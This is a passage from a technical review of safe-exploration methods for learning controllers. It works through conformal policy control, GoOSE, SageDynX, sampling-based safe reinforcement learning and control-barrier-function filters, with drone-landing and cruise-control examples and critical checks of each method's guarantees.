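A small β gives the safe policy, and a large β gives the optimised policy. To follow a policy in between, the drone can draw a landing from the optimised policy, accept it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π_t), and draw again after each rejection. At β = 2, the drone rejects five out of six proposals to land fast.

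The remaining task is to choose β from the data. For each candidate β, the method weights every past action by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the policies that produced the data. It then requires

(Σ w_i l_i + w_max B) / (Σ w_i + w_max) ≤ α

where l_i is the observed loss of action i, w_i is its weight, and w_max is the largest weight that the new action could have. The new action counts as if it will have the worst possible loss.

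Suppose the risk limit is 0.1, the maximum loss is 1 and no past action had any loss. If all weights are equal, the condition is 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.1, which takes 9 calibration points. A new policy needs more safe data if it differs more from the old one. For example, if the new action has weight 5 and each past action has weight 1, the condition becomes 5/(n + 5) ≤ 0.1, which takes 45 points.

In the landing example, suppose the safe policy has made 28 slow, 10 medium and 2 fast landings without a crash. At β = 2, a fast landing is four times as likely as before, and the estimated risk is 4/44, or 9%, which passes. At β = 12, the estimate is 12/52, or 23%, so the optimised policy fails even though the data contain no crash.

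The search starts with the most cautious β and tries bolder ones until one fails, then keeps the last one that passed. The order matters because the estimated risk may not rise steadily. If four increasingly bold policies have estimates of 5%, 8%, 13% and 9%, a search from the bold end would accept the policy with 9%, which may look safe only by luck. The search from the cautious end stops at 13% and keeps the policy with 8%.

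Choosing β from the same data still leaves some selection effect. Theorem 4.6 accounts for it by bounding the expected loss of the next action by

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one observation replaces another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and an average change of 5%, the bound is 14.5%. The change can be much larger with little data. In the landing example, a crash in one of the medium landings would cut the largest permitted β from about 2.3 to 0.6.

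The theorem also requires the policy's probabilities to change smoothly with β. The clipping rule ensures this, because raising β by 10% can't change any action's probability by more than a factor of 1.1. This is an advantage over methods based on kernels or slopes, which assume that an unknown force is smooth. The engineer can check the smoothness of a policy but not of an unknown force.

But if the safe policy never takes an action, π₀(a) = 0, and no value of β can make that action possible. The theorem excludes such actions by assuming that all the policies can take the same actions. If a drone's safe controller never lands faster than 1 m/s, the method will never produce a faster landing. It can make rare actions more common, but it can't certify the first attempt at a new one. It also needs policies that choose actions at random, whereas the planner of Liu and colleagues always flies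 the certified landing with the lowest cost.

The theorem assumes exact weights, which again involve every possible order of the data. In practice, the algorithm treats all past actions as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies, so each weight is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the mixture. The algorithm estimates w_max as the largest weight in a sample of proposed actions, so it can miss a rare action with a larger weight. No proof covers these approximations, and the evidence for them comes from experiments.

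One experiment tested active learning, in which a model chooses the data it learns from. The three data sets covered the motion of a robot arm with eight joints, the noise of aerofoils and the use of medical services. The learner began with 48 records and chose 10 more, favouring those for which a Gaussian process's predictions were most uncertain. The researchers labelled some records infeasible, mostly ones with unusual combinations of features. The method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the risk limit of 0.2 while the model's test error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without risk control.

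This shows that the approximated weights can work with little data, but no arm moved and no choice could do harm. The better accuracy may partly result from the experiment's design, since infeasible records had noisier labels and avoiding them gave the model cleaner data.

A harder experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model proposed strings of 32 symbols, in which certain neighbouring pairs were forbidden. Over 20 rounds of training, the model learned to propose strings with higher scores, but without risk control more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method let the researchers control this rate by choosing α. Setting α above 0.6 gave slightly better results than no control, because the model wasted fewer proposals. A limit this high is useful when each failure wastes one laboratory test, but it is too high for landing a drone, where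 a failure is a crash.

### Carrying a margin over to a new plan

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues keep ordinary calibration and add an allowance for the change of plan. After each episode, they run the current plan many times and calculate a conformal margin q from the results. The margin r′ for the next plan must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + b · (largest change in any control input)

where b limits how far the pedestrian's path can move when the car's inputs change by one unit. The next plan itself depends on r′, so the algorithm needs to know how strongly. Let κ be b times the largest change in the plan per unit of margin. If r is the current margin and q is smaller, the smallest valid choice is

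r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In a simulation with one controlled drone among five others, the margin r started at 8 m, κ was 0.6 and the first q was about 1.3 m. The next margin was therefore 3.8 m, and by the fifth episode it shrank to about 1 m.

Of these repairs, this one gives the guarantee best suited to a flight. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the next plan stays safe for its *whole trajectory* with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee requires a safe first margin, a planner that finds a solution, and a valid b. Because b comes from limits on how steeply the dynamics can change, it relies on the kind of assumption that conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

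Such limits can be very loose. For the published pedestrian model, the formula in the proof gives a b of about 190, even if the car and the pedestrian always stay at least 0.8 apart. With that b, changing the car's speed by 1 could move the pedestrian by up to 190, although at that distance the pedestrian walks less than 6 in the whole simulation. A useful b has to be estimated from data, which the method allows, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate.

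In the car simulation, the corrected margin settled at about 0.78 and contained the pedestrian at the target rate of 90%. A margin calibrated once and never updated was smaller, about 0.54, but the pedestrian almost always moved outside it.

The drone simulation is weaker evidence. All four versions of the algorithm, including those without the correction, avoided every collision because the other drones had learned to keep out of the way. The algorithm also calculated a margin for each of the five drones and used the largest. This margin is guaranteed to hold with 90% probability for each drone separately, but possibly only 50% for all five together. Using the largest deviation among the five drones in each run as the score would fix this. The proof that the margins settle requires κ below 1/3, so it doesn't explain why they settled with κ = 0.6.

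### When one failure destroys the machine

*Conformal Policy Control* describes its guarantee as natural for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a single action. In the landing example, suppose slow and medium landings never crash but half of the fast ones do. At β = 2, one landing in five is fast, so the overall risk is 10% and the policy meets its limit, even though each fast landing has a 50% chance of crashing.

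Small risks also add up over many flights. For a 99% chance of surviving 100 independent flights, the risk per flight must be about 1 in 10,000. Certifying that risk takes 9,999 flights without a failure if all flights have equal weight, and 49,995 if the new action has weight 5 and each earlier flight has weight 1. No calculation can reduce the 9,999 without further assumptions, because if exactly one of n + 1 exchangeable flights fails, the chance that it is the last one is 1/(n + 1), however well the others went.

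The calibration data can also understate the risk, because a drone that is still flying has no crashes in its record. Imagine 100 drones that each have a 20% chance of crashing on every flight. After nine flights, about 13 are left, all with perfect records, and the formula puts their risk on the next flight at no more than 10%. About three of the 13 will crash on that flight. This is within the limit when averaged over the original 100, but only because the other 87 have already crashed. *Conformal Policy Control* rules this case out by assuming that the safe policy really is safe, which a clean record can't establish.

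Adjusting the threshold online doesn't help either, because it corrects the margin after a miss, when the drone may already be destroyed. The stricter guarantee of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues protects against an unlucky calibration set, but it still allows one flight in ten to fail at α = 0.1.

Conformal prediction is more useful for a drone when exceeding the margin is a warning rather than a crash. An engineer can calibrate the deviation from the planned path, as in the first example, and leave enough room for the drone to recover if the deviation exceeds the 12 cm margin. A miss rate of 10% may then be acceptable. But the calibration doesn't limit how far the drone can deviate when it misses. The worst tenth of landings could deviate by 13 cm or by 2 m, and ruling out a 2 m deviation requires an assumption about the force, such as a limit on its slope.

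## Choosing the next experiment

An error bound usually certifies many flight plans, so the learner must choose among them. The most informative plans are often too uncertain to certify, so a useful rule is to pick certified plans whose data will make it possible to certify better ones.

### The boldest certified plan

Liu and colleagues use the simplest rule, which is to fly the certified landing with the lowest cost. This works well when the candidates differ only in speed, because the fastest certified landing is then the one closest to those not yet certified.

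The rule can get stuck when plans differ in more than one way. Suppose the planner has certified landing A, which takes 3.0 seconds, and landing B, which takes 3.2 seconds. Landing C would take only 2.5 seconds, but the planner can't certify it without data on the force of the air at 0.8 m/s close to the floor. Only B passes through those conditions. The rule picks A every time, so the drone never collects the data for C, although a single flight of B might have been enough.

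The rule also wastes trials once the drone has reached the true limit. If 1.6 m/s is the fastest safe descent, the drone keeps flying at that speed, and the rule doesn't check whether more flights there could lead to a faster safe descent.

### Learning only the boundary that matters

SafeOpt tests settings that could enlarge the safe set as well as settings that could be the best. Its successor StageOpt enlarges the safe set as far as possible before it looks for the best setting. Both can spend many trials on parts of the safe set's boundary that don't matter for the goal. For example, if a drone only needs to land, a method that expands the whole safe set will still look for the fastest safe descent that levels off half a metre above the floor.

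GoOSE, which Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause presented in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* in 2019, learns about safety only where the goal requires it. It works as an add-on to an ordinary search algorithm that ignores safety:

1. The search algorithm proposes the setting it would most like to test, out of all those that could still turn out to be safe.
2. If GoOSE has already certified this setting, the learner tests it.
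3. Otherwise, GoOSE looks for uncertified settings that lead towards the proposal. It then tests the most uncertain certified setting whose result could certify one of them.
4. GoOSE repeats the third step until it can certify the proposal or rule it out. If it rules the proposal out, the search algorithm has to propose something else.

GoOSE can still waste trials near the boundary when the search algorithm proposes a promising setting that turns out to be unsafe. In the worst case, it has to explore every setting it can safely reach, and its bound on the number of measurements covers this case.

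Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on 64 simulated rover journeys over real Martian terrain, where the rover had to avoid steep slopes. GoOSE found a first safe path with 30% as many measurements as an earlier algorithm that explores the whole safe set. Its exploration cost, a measure of travel, was 12.7% of the earlier algorithm's. A third algorithm's exploration cost was 0.7% of the earlier algorithm's, but it can't guarantee finding a path. In 800 artificial grid worlds, GoOSE needed about 40% as many measurements as the earlier algorithm.

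GoOSE also beat SafeOpt and StageOpt at optimisation, but the test favoured it because the function to maximise was also the safety function. The best setting was therefore always the safest one, and trials near the safety boundary were especially unhelpful. In a fast landing, the best plan lies at the boundary. GoOSE would still avoid flights that explore irrelevant parts of the boundary, but it would probably save fewer trials than in this test. The experiments also fixed the confidence multiplier at 3, so the safety theorem doesn't apply to them.

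GoOSE assumes that every move ends where the learner intended. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends it to moves with random outcomes whose probabilities are known. Suppose a rover driving to a safe patch of ground has a 10% chance of sliding onto a neighbouring slope. The extended method permits the move only if it can certify that the slope is safe too and that the rover can get back from either place without leaving certified ground.

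For continuous states, Shinde and colleagues drop the requirement that the robot have a safe way back. They accept that the robot may fail to finish its task, but say that it stays safe at each moment. This is reasonable for a rover that can stop and wait, but not for a falling drone.

### Plans that give information either way

Because the unknown force also affects its motion, a drone that plans to measure the force at 1.2 m/s may reach only 1.0 m/s.

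Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, solve this problem with two sets of plans. The *pessimistic set* contains the plans that are safe under every model still consistent with the data. The *optimistic set* contains the plans that are safe, with a small margin, under at least one such model, so any plan outside it can be ignored. The system carries out only plans from the pessimistic set, and every plan must end in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe.

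The rule searches the pessimistic plans for one that would reach an uncertain state under at least one plausible model. The flight is informative even if the real system follows a different model and misses that state.

Suppose the drone plans to reach 1.2 m/s under a model in which the air offers little resistance. If the model is right, the drone reaches that speed and measures the force there. If the air resists more strongly, the drone falls short, so the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way. A plausible model can be badly wrong only where the uncertainty is large, so the drone has measured the force at another uncertain state.

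To make this precise, let w be the width of the interval that the model predicts for the next state. The planner looks for a state where w is at least ε_d, and the proof shows that the flight will include a measurement where w is at least ε_c. Suppose it didn't, so that w stayed below ε_c along the whole real trajectory. In one step, the gap between the planned and the real state could then grow by at most a factor of L + L_w, plus ε_c + η. Here L is the steepest slope of the dynamics, L_w is the steepest slope of w, and η is the largest possible noise. Over a plan of H steps, the gap would stay below S(ε_c + η), where

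S = 1 + (L + L_w) + (L + L_w)² + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1)

The uncertainty at the planned state could exceed the uncertainty at the real one by at most L_w times this gap, so it would be below

ε_d = ε_c + L_w S(ε_c + η)

This contradicts the choice of a state where w is at least ε_d.

The gap between the two thresholds can be large. With L = 1, L_w = 0.1, no noise and ε_c = 0.01, a 20-step plan needs a target uncertainty of 0.067, and a 40-step plan needs 0.45. Noise of up to 0.01 raises the 20-step figure to 0.12, and no choice of ε_c can then bring it below 0.057. The method is therefore best suited to short plans and small disturbances.

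### The finite-time result

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays safe throughout and exploration ends after a finite number of plans. By then, the pessimistic set includes essentially every plan that is truly safe with a margin ε and that safe exploration can reach, though some plans may need a few extra steps to reach their starting state. The system learns in one continuous run, without being reset between experiments.

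The number of plans is at most the largest n for which

n / (β_n² γ_n) ≤ 8H / (ε_c² ln(1 + H/σ²))

where β_n is the confidence multiplier, γ_n the maximum information gain and σ the noise level used by the Gaussian process. With H = 20, σ = 0.1 and ε_c = 0.1, the right side is about 2,100. If β is 5 and γ is 10, the bound allows about 526,000 plans of 20 steps each. The theorem therefore shows that exploration ends, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how long it takes.

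The proof requires a known limit on the RKHS norm, which the earlier SafeOpt experiments showed is hard to supply. It also requires limits on the slopes and the noise, and an information gain that grows slowly enough. A known controller must keep the system inside the safe region under every plausible model, and under each of those models some controller must be able to steer the system between any two states in the region within a limited time. A drone hovering well above the ground might meet both conditions. Because of the noise, the margin ε can't be arbitrarily small.

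A lower bound shows how much of this effort is unavoidable. Prajapat and colleagues consider the special case where the next state depends only on the input and the reward is the next state itself. Learning to control this system is the same problem as finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy measurements, for which other researchers had already proved a lower bound. With a squared-exponential kernel and n state variables, any algorithm that comes within about ε of the best reward needs a number of samples proportional to at least

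(σ²/ε²) (ln(B/ε))^(n/2)

where B is the norm limit. The upper bound for their own algorithm grows as (1/ε²)(ln(1/ε))^(2n). They call this close to optimal because the two differ only by powers of a logarithm. But for ε = 0.01, B = 1 and four state variables, the logarithmic factors are about 21 and 200,000, so the gap is still a factor of nearly 10,000, leaving aside the constants. It is wider for the rougher Matérn kernel.

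### Racing and drone experiments

Exploring every safe plan is unnecessary when the system has a particular task. Prajapat and colleagues therefore add an algorithm, SageDynX, that compares the highest reward any plan in the optimistic set could earn under its most favourable model with the reward the best pessimistic plan is sure to earn. If the two rewards are close, further exploration could not improve the result much, so the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it looks for another informative safe plan, preferably near the optimistic one. It replans as soon as it has collected useful data. It always keeps a safe way back but does not have to take it.

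In simulation, a drone with six state variables and two inputs had to follow a heart-shaped path despite unknown aerodynamic forces, and a car with four state variables had to follow a race track. Prajapat and colleagues compared SageDynX with a controller that never learned and with one that explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before pursuing the task. They added up how far each controller was over time from one that knew the true dynamics. Across ten random seeds, SageDynX's total was about a tenth of the others' in both tasks. Calculating a sequence of inputs for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time control.

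These results support learning during the task, but the measure favors that approach. A controller that explores at random for 500 steps accumulates a large total before it starts following the path, however well it flies afterwards. The software checks safety on a finite number of sampled models, so its guarantee depends on whether those samples cover the real system.

### Safety on a finite number of models

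*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on how many sampled models are enough. The algorithm draws M random models from a Gaussian process before learning begins. After each episode, it clips every model to the range that the data still allow. It then looks for the controller that has the highest predicted reward while meeting the safety constraint on all M models with some margin.

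If at least one sampled model is within a distance ζ of the true system everywhere, the reserve covers the remaining difference. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ if

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of state variables and B is the norm limit. The *small-ball exponent* φ describes how rarely a random function stays close to zero. It is defined so that a function drawn from the Gaussian process stays within ζ of zero everywhere with probability e^(−φ).

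Take B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05. With one state variable, a random model is close enough with probability of at least e^(−3), or about 5%, and 59 models suffice. With more state variables, a single random model has to be close in all of them at once:

| State variables | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 2 | about 1,200 |
| 3 | about 24,000 |
| 4 | about 488,000 |
| 12 (a quadrotor) | about 10¹⁶ |

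An exponent of 1 is also generous, because it means that 37% of random functions stay within ζ of zero, so ζ must be at least half the initial standard deviation. The safety theorem requires a much smaller ζ. If an episode has 100 steps, the cost is at most 1 per step, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the starting controller stays 10 cost units below the limit, then ζ must be below 0.0001. With an initial standard deviation of 1, even one state variable then requires at least 277,000 models. Vignola and colleagues describe their bound as a worst case and report that far fewer models were enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

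The algorithm treats exploration as another constraint. The controller maximises the reward, but its path must accumulate a minimum amount of predicted uncertainty. If the most rewarding path already meets this minimum, the constraint changes nothing. If no safe controller can meet it, exploration ends. Many methods instead add a bonus for visiting uncertain states, and engineers have to decide how much the bonus should count against the reward. This algorithm needs no bonus, but engineers still have to choose the minimum, which affected how quickly the algorithm learned in the experiments.

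In simulations of a pendulum and a cart with a pole, the algorithm met its safety constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the constraint in both tasks. On the pendulum, the algorithm also learned faster than two versions of an earlier method, ActSafe, that spent their first three or five episodes only exploring.

Vignola and colleagues then tested a version with neural networks on a remote-controlled race car driving around a stack of tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second and took the five most recent measurements as input, 45 numbers in total, because measurements arrived with a delay. It started with a model trained on recorded drives. In three runs, the car earned more reward than with its initial controller and stayed within the cost limit, while a version that relied on the average prediction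 had higher costs during training. This is useful evidence from a fast machine, although the theorem doesn't apply to neural networks.

The guarantee limits only the *expected total cost* of an episode, so it permits occasional crashes and doesn't keep every state safe. For the race car, the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, so an occasional light collision could be acceptable. The drone in the landing problem needs a stricter guarantee. The method also assumes somebody resets the system after each episode.

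### Where exploration stops

A more accurate model lets the system explore a larger region safely, and data from that region make the model more accurate. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) examines where this process ends.

The *feasible zone* contains the pairs of states and actions from which the system can stay safe forever, whichever of the plausible next states occurs. The algorithm finds the largest such zone under the current model and measures the outcome of every pair inside it. It then uses a Lipschitz constant to rule out possible next states for pairs outside the zone, and repeats. The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. On a finite grid, both eventually stop changing, which is the equilibrium. Expanding the zone further would require an additional assumption about the system.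 The analysis assumes there is no noise and that the learner can choose any starting state.

To rule out every impossible next state, an algorithm would have to check whether each candidate belongs to at least one complete model that satisfies the Lipschitz limit. This is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm only compares pairs of inputs. It discards a next state if some other input has no plausible outcome close enough to it. This can leave some impossible outcomes in the model, which makes the zone smaller but not unsafe.

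The final size of the zone depends heavily on the Lipschitz constant. One test used a *double integrator*, a system whose input changes its velocity, with positions and velocities restricted to whole numbers. The system's true Lipschitz constant is about 1.73.

| Assumed constant | Share of the true feasible zone found | Iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% | 8 |
| 1.90 | 100% | 10 |
| 2.00 | 1.08% | 2 |
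| 2.50 | 0.84% | 1 |

Overestimating the constant by 16% stopped exploration almost completely. The grid probably explains why the change is so sudden. For two inputs one grid step apart, a constant of 1.73 or 1.90 allows the next states to differ by at most one diagonal step, which has length 1.41. At 2.00, they can differ by two grid steps. In a continuous system, exploration might decrease more gradually as the constant increases.

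The algorithm found 96% of the feasible zone for a simulated unicycle and 52% for a pendulum. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether the rest of the pendulum's zone was impossible to explore safely or the algorithm missed it because of the approximation. When the constant is unknown, they suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the algorithm finds a reasonable solution, without going below the true value. This advice is risky because a larger zone can be mistaken for success even when the constant is already too low.

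### Safe regions with no safe route to them

Some safe regions remain undiscovered however long the system explores. For example, if a drone can fly past either side of a pillar, any gradual change from the left-hand route to the right-hand one must at some point pass through the pillar. The guarantee of Prajapat and colleagues covers only plans that connect to a certified plan through a continuous series of safe plans, and Vignola and colleagues make the same restriction.

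The required margin can also cut off one safe region from another. If a gap between two pillars leaves 5 cm on each side of the drone, a method that requires a 6 cm margin won't send the drone through. A margin under 5 cm would reconnect the regions but require a more accurate model.

Methods that rely only on a Lipschitz constant provably can't cross an unsafe gap. If the constant is valid, every ball of certified settings is safe. The next test must lie inside one of these balls, so the balls form a connected chain, and a chain of safe settings that starts on one side of the gap can't reach the other.

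A learned model of the dynamics can sometimes do better. If the air behaves the same way on both sides of the pillar, a model learned from flights on the left also applies on the right, and a planner may be able to use it to certify the right-hand route directly. Yang and colleagues note that their theory permits such jumps, although in practice exploration usually expands from the edge of the current zone.

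The jump is impossible if only data from the far side can show that it is safe. An engineer would then need other data, such as wind-tunnel measurements, or a second safe starting point.

### Cheaper exploration

A method may also be too slow to run on the machine. The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, called the *Nadaraya–Watson estimator*. The algorithm keeps running totals for every cell of a grid. A new measurement changes only the totals of nearby cells, so the update time does not grow with the number of measurements.

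The error bound needs a Lipschitz constant L but no RKHS norm. If N measurements lie within a distance λ of a cell and count equally, the bound is

Lλ + (σ/N) √(1 + N) √(2 ln((2|S|/δ) √(1 + N)))

where σ is the noise level and |S| is the number of cells. The term Lλ allows for the difference between the cell and its neighbours, and the rest allows for noise. One of the tests had 400 cells, with L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. The bound is then 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It can never fall below 0.08, however many measurements there are. A smaller λ would lower this limit, but fewer measurements would then count for each cell.

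The algorithm first explores until its uncertainty about the certified cells is low enough, then looks for the route through them with the highest reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never enters an unsafe cell.

Murali and colleagues tested their algorithm on a map of Martian terrain, where its exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP, an earlier algorithm based on Gaussian processes. Their algorithm caused no safety violations, while SNO-MDP caused one. They also report that their algorithm certified 1,979 states and SNO-MDP only 674. The 1,979 can't be a count of distinct cells, because the map they describe has 40 × 40 = 1,600 cells, and a sixth of those are unsafe. The comparison is also uneven, since their version of SNO-MDP deliberately stops expanding its safe set when the best route appears to lie inside it. This probably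 reduced the number of measurements but seems to have led to a worse final route, which earned an average reward of 0.57, compared with 0.98 for the new algorithm.

The algorithm assumes that the learner knows where each action leads and is uncertain only about which places are safe and rewarding. This suits a slow rover with a map, but in a fast landing the motion is also uncertain. Murali and colleagues also acknowledge that their method needs more measurements than one based on Gaussian processes. The saved computation may justify the extra measurements for a rover with a weak computer, but for a drone each extra measurement near the limit means more risky flying, which matters far more than ten seconds of computing time.

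## What to do when no action can be certified

Exploration can also stall because the model is too uncertain to certify any action. A moving system still has to do something, even though its safety filter returns no action.

### A filter without a solution

Many safety filters use a *control barrier function* h(x), which is positive inside the safety set and zero on its boundary, like the one that kept the humanoid robot away from obstacles. For a system ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, h changes at the rate

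ḣ(x,u) = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)

and h counts as a control barrier function if every state has a permitted input with

ḣ(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety value h may fall quickly while it is large, but it must stop falling at the boundary. The filter permits only inputs that meet this condition.

With a learned model, the filter only has a prediction of ḣ. If the prediction can be wrong by e(x,u), the filter has to require

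predicted ḣ(x,u) − e(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x))

This tightened condition may have no solution even when the original one does.

Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, use the example of a car approaching a slower one that drives at 14 m/s. Their barrier is h = z − 1.8v, where z is the gap in metres and v the car's speed in m/s, so the car has to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind. The barrier includes the speed because braking changes the speed immediately but the gap only later. If the car drives at 20 m/s and brakes at b m/s², then

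ḣ = (14 − 20) + 1.8b = 1.8b − 6

If α(h) = h and the gap is 40 m, then h = 4. With an exact model, the car has to brake at 1.1 m/s² or more. If the car has never braked hard and the model's deceleration could be wrong by 5 m/s², the filter requires 6.1 m/s². Brakes that can deliver at most 8 m/s² can still meet this requirement. At the same speed and a gap of 36.6 m, the filter requires the full 8 m/s², and at any smaller gap it has no solution. At the edge of the safety set, 36 m, it would require 8.3 m/s².

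With an exact model, braking at 3.3 m/s² would be enough at the edge, so the car could easily stay safe, but the filter can't prove it. Braking as hard as possible would probably work here, but a tilting drone or a walking robot has no single input that is obviously safe.

### Measuring before the need arises

Castañeda and colleagues try to prevent the failure by learning early how the system responds to safe inputs. Ordinary driving doesn't provide this information, because a car accelerating towards its desired speed collects plenty of data on acceleration and almost none on braking.

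The method starts from an approximate model and uses a Gaussian process (GP) to learn the error in the predicted ḣ. The error bound grows with the size of the input because the input's effect on ḣ is also uncertain. Suppose the model estimates that each m/s² of braking raises ḣ by w, with standard deviation s. With an error bound of β standard deviations, the worst-case increase is w − βs. If w is 1.8 and βs is 1, each unit of braking adds at least 0.8, so enough braking will satisfy the filter's condition. If βs is 2, the worst case is a decrease of 0.2 per unit, so braking harder makes that condition more difficult to meet.

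With several inputs, w becomes a vector and the uncertainty a matrix Σ. The algorithm calculates the smallest eigenvalue of

β²Σ − wwᵀ

A negative value means that the estimated effect is larger than its error bound in at least one input direction. A large enough input in that direction then solves the filter's problem. The algorithm checks this value at every time step, and when it rises close to zero, applies an input in the safe direction, records the response and updates the model. Control engineers call this *event-triggered* data collection. The algorithm also takes measurements at regular intervals to improve ordinary performance.

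In the simulation, the car started at 20 m/s, 100 m behind the other car, with a target speed of 24 m/s. Its approximate model had the wrong mass and rolling resistance. The car left the safety set when its filter relied on this model. It also left the set when the filter learned only from the regular measurements, because that filter had no solution once the car got close. The full algorithm kept the car safe without any earlier data. It did this by braking briefly several times as a test while the other car was still far away, which slowed the car down with no immediate need. With good data from earlier drives, the algorithm didn't need these tests.

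Castañeda and colleagues prove that the system stays in the safety set with probability at least 1 − δ, for as long as the equations of motion have a unique solution. The proof assumes that h is a valid barrier for the real system, that a safe direction is known at the start, and that new measurements never cancel it completely.

It also puts no limit on the inputs, although the brakes' limit caused the failure in the example above. If βs is 1.7, each unit of braking adds at least 0.1 to ḣ, so the eigenvalue test passes. But raising ḣ by 6 would then take 60 m/s² of braking. The proof also relies on SafeOpt's original confidence multiplier, which was about 630 in the earlier example. With that value, s would have to be below 0.003 for the brakes to count as a safe direction.

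### Measuring at the last moment

In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) wait until the filter is about to fail and then collect the missing data. Their method needs neither an approximate model nor a backup controller. It does need a known barrier h for which, in every state, some input achieves ḣ ≥ −α(h) + ε, where ε is a positive margin.

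A GP gives a lower and an upper limit on ḣ for each input:

∇h(x) · μ(x,u) ± L_h β σ(x,u)

Here μ is the predicted motion, σ its standard deviation and L_h the steepest slope of h. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Look for inputs whose lower limit is above −α(h) + ε/2. If there are any, apply the one closest to the controller's proposal.
2. If there are none, apply the input with the highest *upper* limit for a short time Δt.
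3. Measure how the state changed during step 2, update the GP and try again.

The second step uses a bandit rule to pick the input that would be safest if every error in the model were favourable.

Each test is bound to be informative. Since the filter has just failed, the lower limit of the chosen input is at most −α(h) + ε/2. Its upper limit is at least −α(h) + ε, because some input really achieves that much and the chosen one has the highest upper limit of all. The two limits are therefore at least ε/2 apart, so the algorithm measures only where the model is quite uncertain. A GP can't stay this uncertain forever, and the filter works everywhere in the safety set after N measurements if

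N > 32 β² L_h² (γ₁ + … + γ_n) / (ε² ln(1 + 1/σ_n²))

where γᵢ is the maximum information gain for the i-th state variable and σ_n is the noise level. The system must not reach the boundary before then. If the state changes by at most L_ẋ per second, and α has a slope of at most L_α, this requires

Δt < ε / (2 L_α L_h L_ẋ N)

By the theorem, a system starting with α(h) ≥ ε stays in the safety set with probability at least 1 − δ and collects at most N measurements. The published version reverses the condition on Δt and omits the 2, but the proof requires the form given here.

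The condition is very hard to meet. With ε = 1, L_h = 2, β = 5, a noise level of 0.1 and a total information gain of 10, the bound on N is about 6,900. If L_α is 1 and the state changes by at most 10 units per second, Δt must be below 4 microseconds. Within that time, the computer would have to update a GP whose matrix can reach 48 million entries.

Long tests are dangerous because the first inputs tested can be completely wrong. Without a model, the GP predicts zero effect for every input, and its uncertainty grows with the size of the input. Full throttle and full braking then have the same upper limit, so the car may accelerate towards the one in front. If it does so at 5 m/s² when h is 0.6 and its speed is 20 m/s, h falls by 15 per second. A test of 10 microseconds lowers h by 0.00015, but a test of a tenth of a second lowers it by 1.5 and takes the car out of the safety set. Capone and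 colleagues expect such inputs to be acceptable because they are "optimistically" the safest, but this is weak evidence before the GP has any data.

In the cruise-control simulation, the car stayed safe for the full 100 seconds, and the filter needed no new data after about six seconds. The GP used ten initial data points, but only to set the kernel. The sampling time Δt was 0.00001 seconds, which means 100,000 updates per second, while the real race car in the earlier experiments ran at 60. Real brakes also can't switch on and off 100,000 times per second.

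A simulated quadrotor with the same sampling time explored for about two seconds and then hovered safely. However, its rotors could produce an acceleration of up to about 1,500 times gravity, so the result is weak evidence about a real drone, which can run out of thrust.

Capone and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from different starting points, with longer sampling times. Both the bandit rule and randomly chosen inputs failed in some of these runs, but the bandit rule did better. It therefore seems a good way to choose the next measurement even where the theorem doesn't apply.

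This method and the previous one both require a known barrier. A landing drone lacks one, because the right barrier depends on the unknown force of the air.

### Falling back on a trusted policy

If the engineer has a controller that is safe but slow, the system can switch to it whenever no better action passes the check. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) build their SOOPER algorithm on this idea in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. The safe controller may come from a simulator or recorded data.

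A fallback is only useful if it still works when the system needs it. SOOPER therefore checks, *before* each new action, what would happen if the trusted policy took over right afterwards. It permits the action only if

cost so far + γᵗ Q(x,u) < d

where d is the cost limit for an episode and Q is a cautious estimate of the cost of taking action u and then following the trusted policy. The factor γᵗ gives later costs less weight. If the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the weighted estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the system may take the action. If the estimate is 7, the trusted policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

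To make Q cautious, the algorithm adds a penalty to the cost of each predicted step. The penalty is the model's standard deviation multiplied by

C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) β/σ

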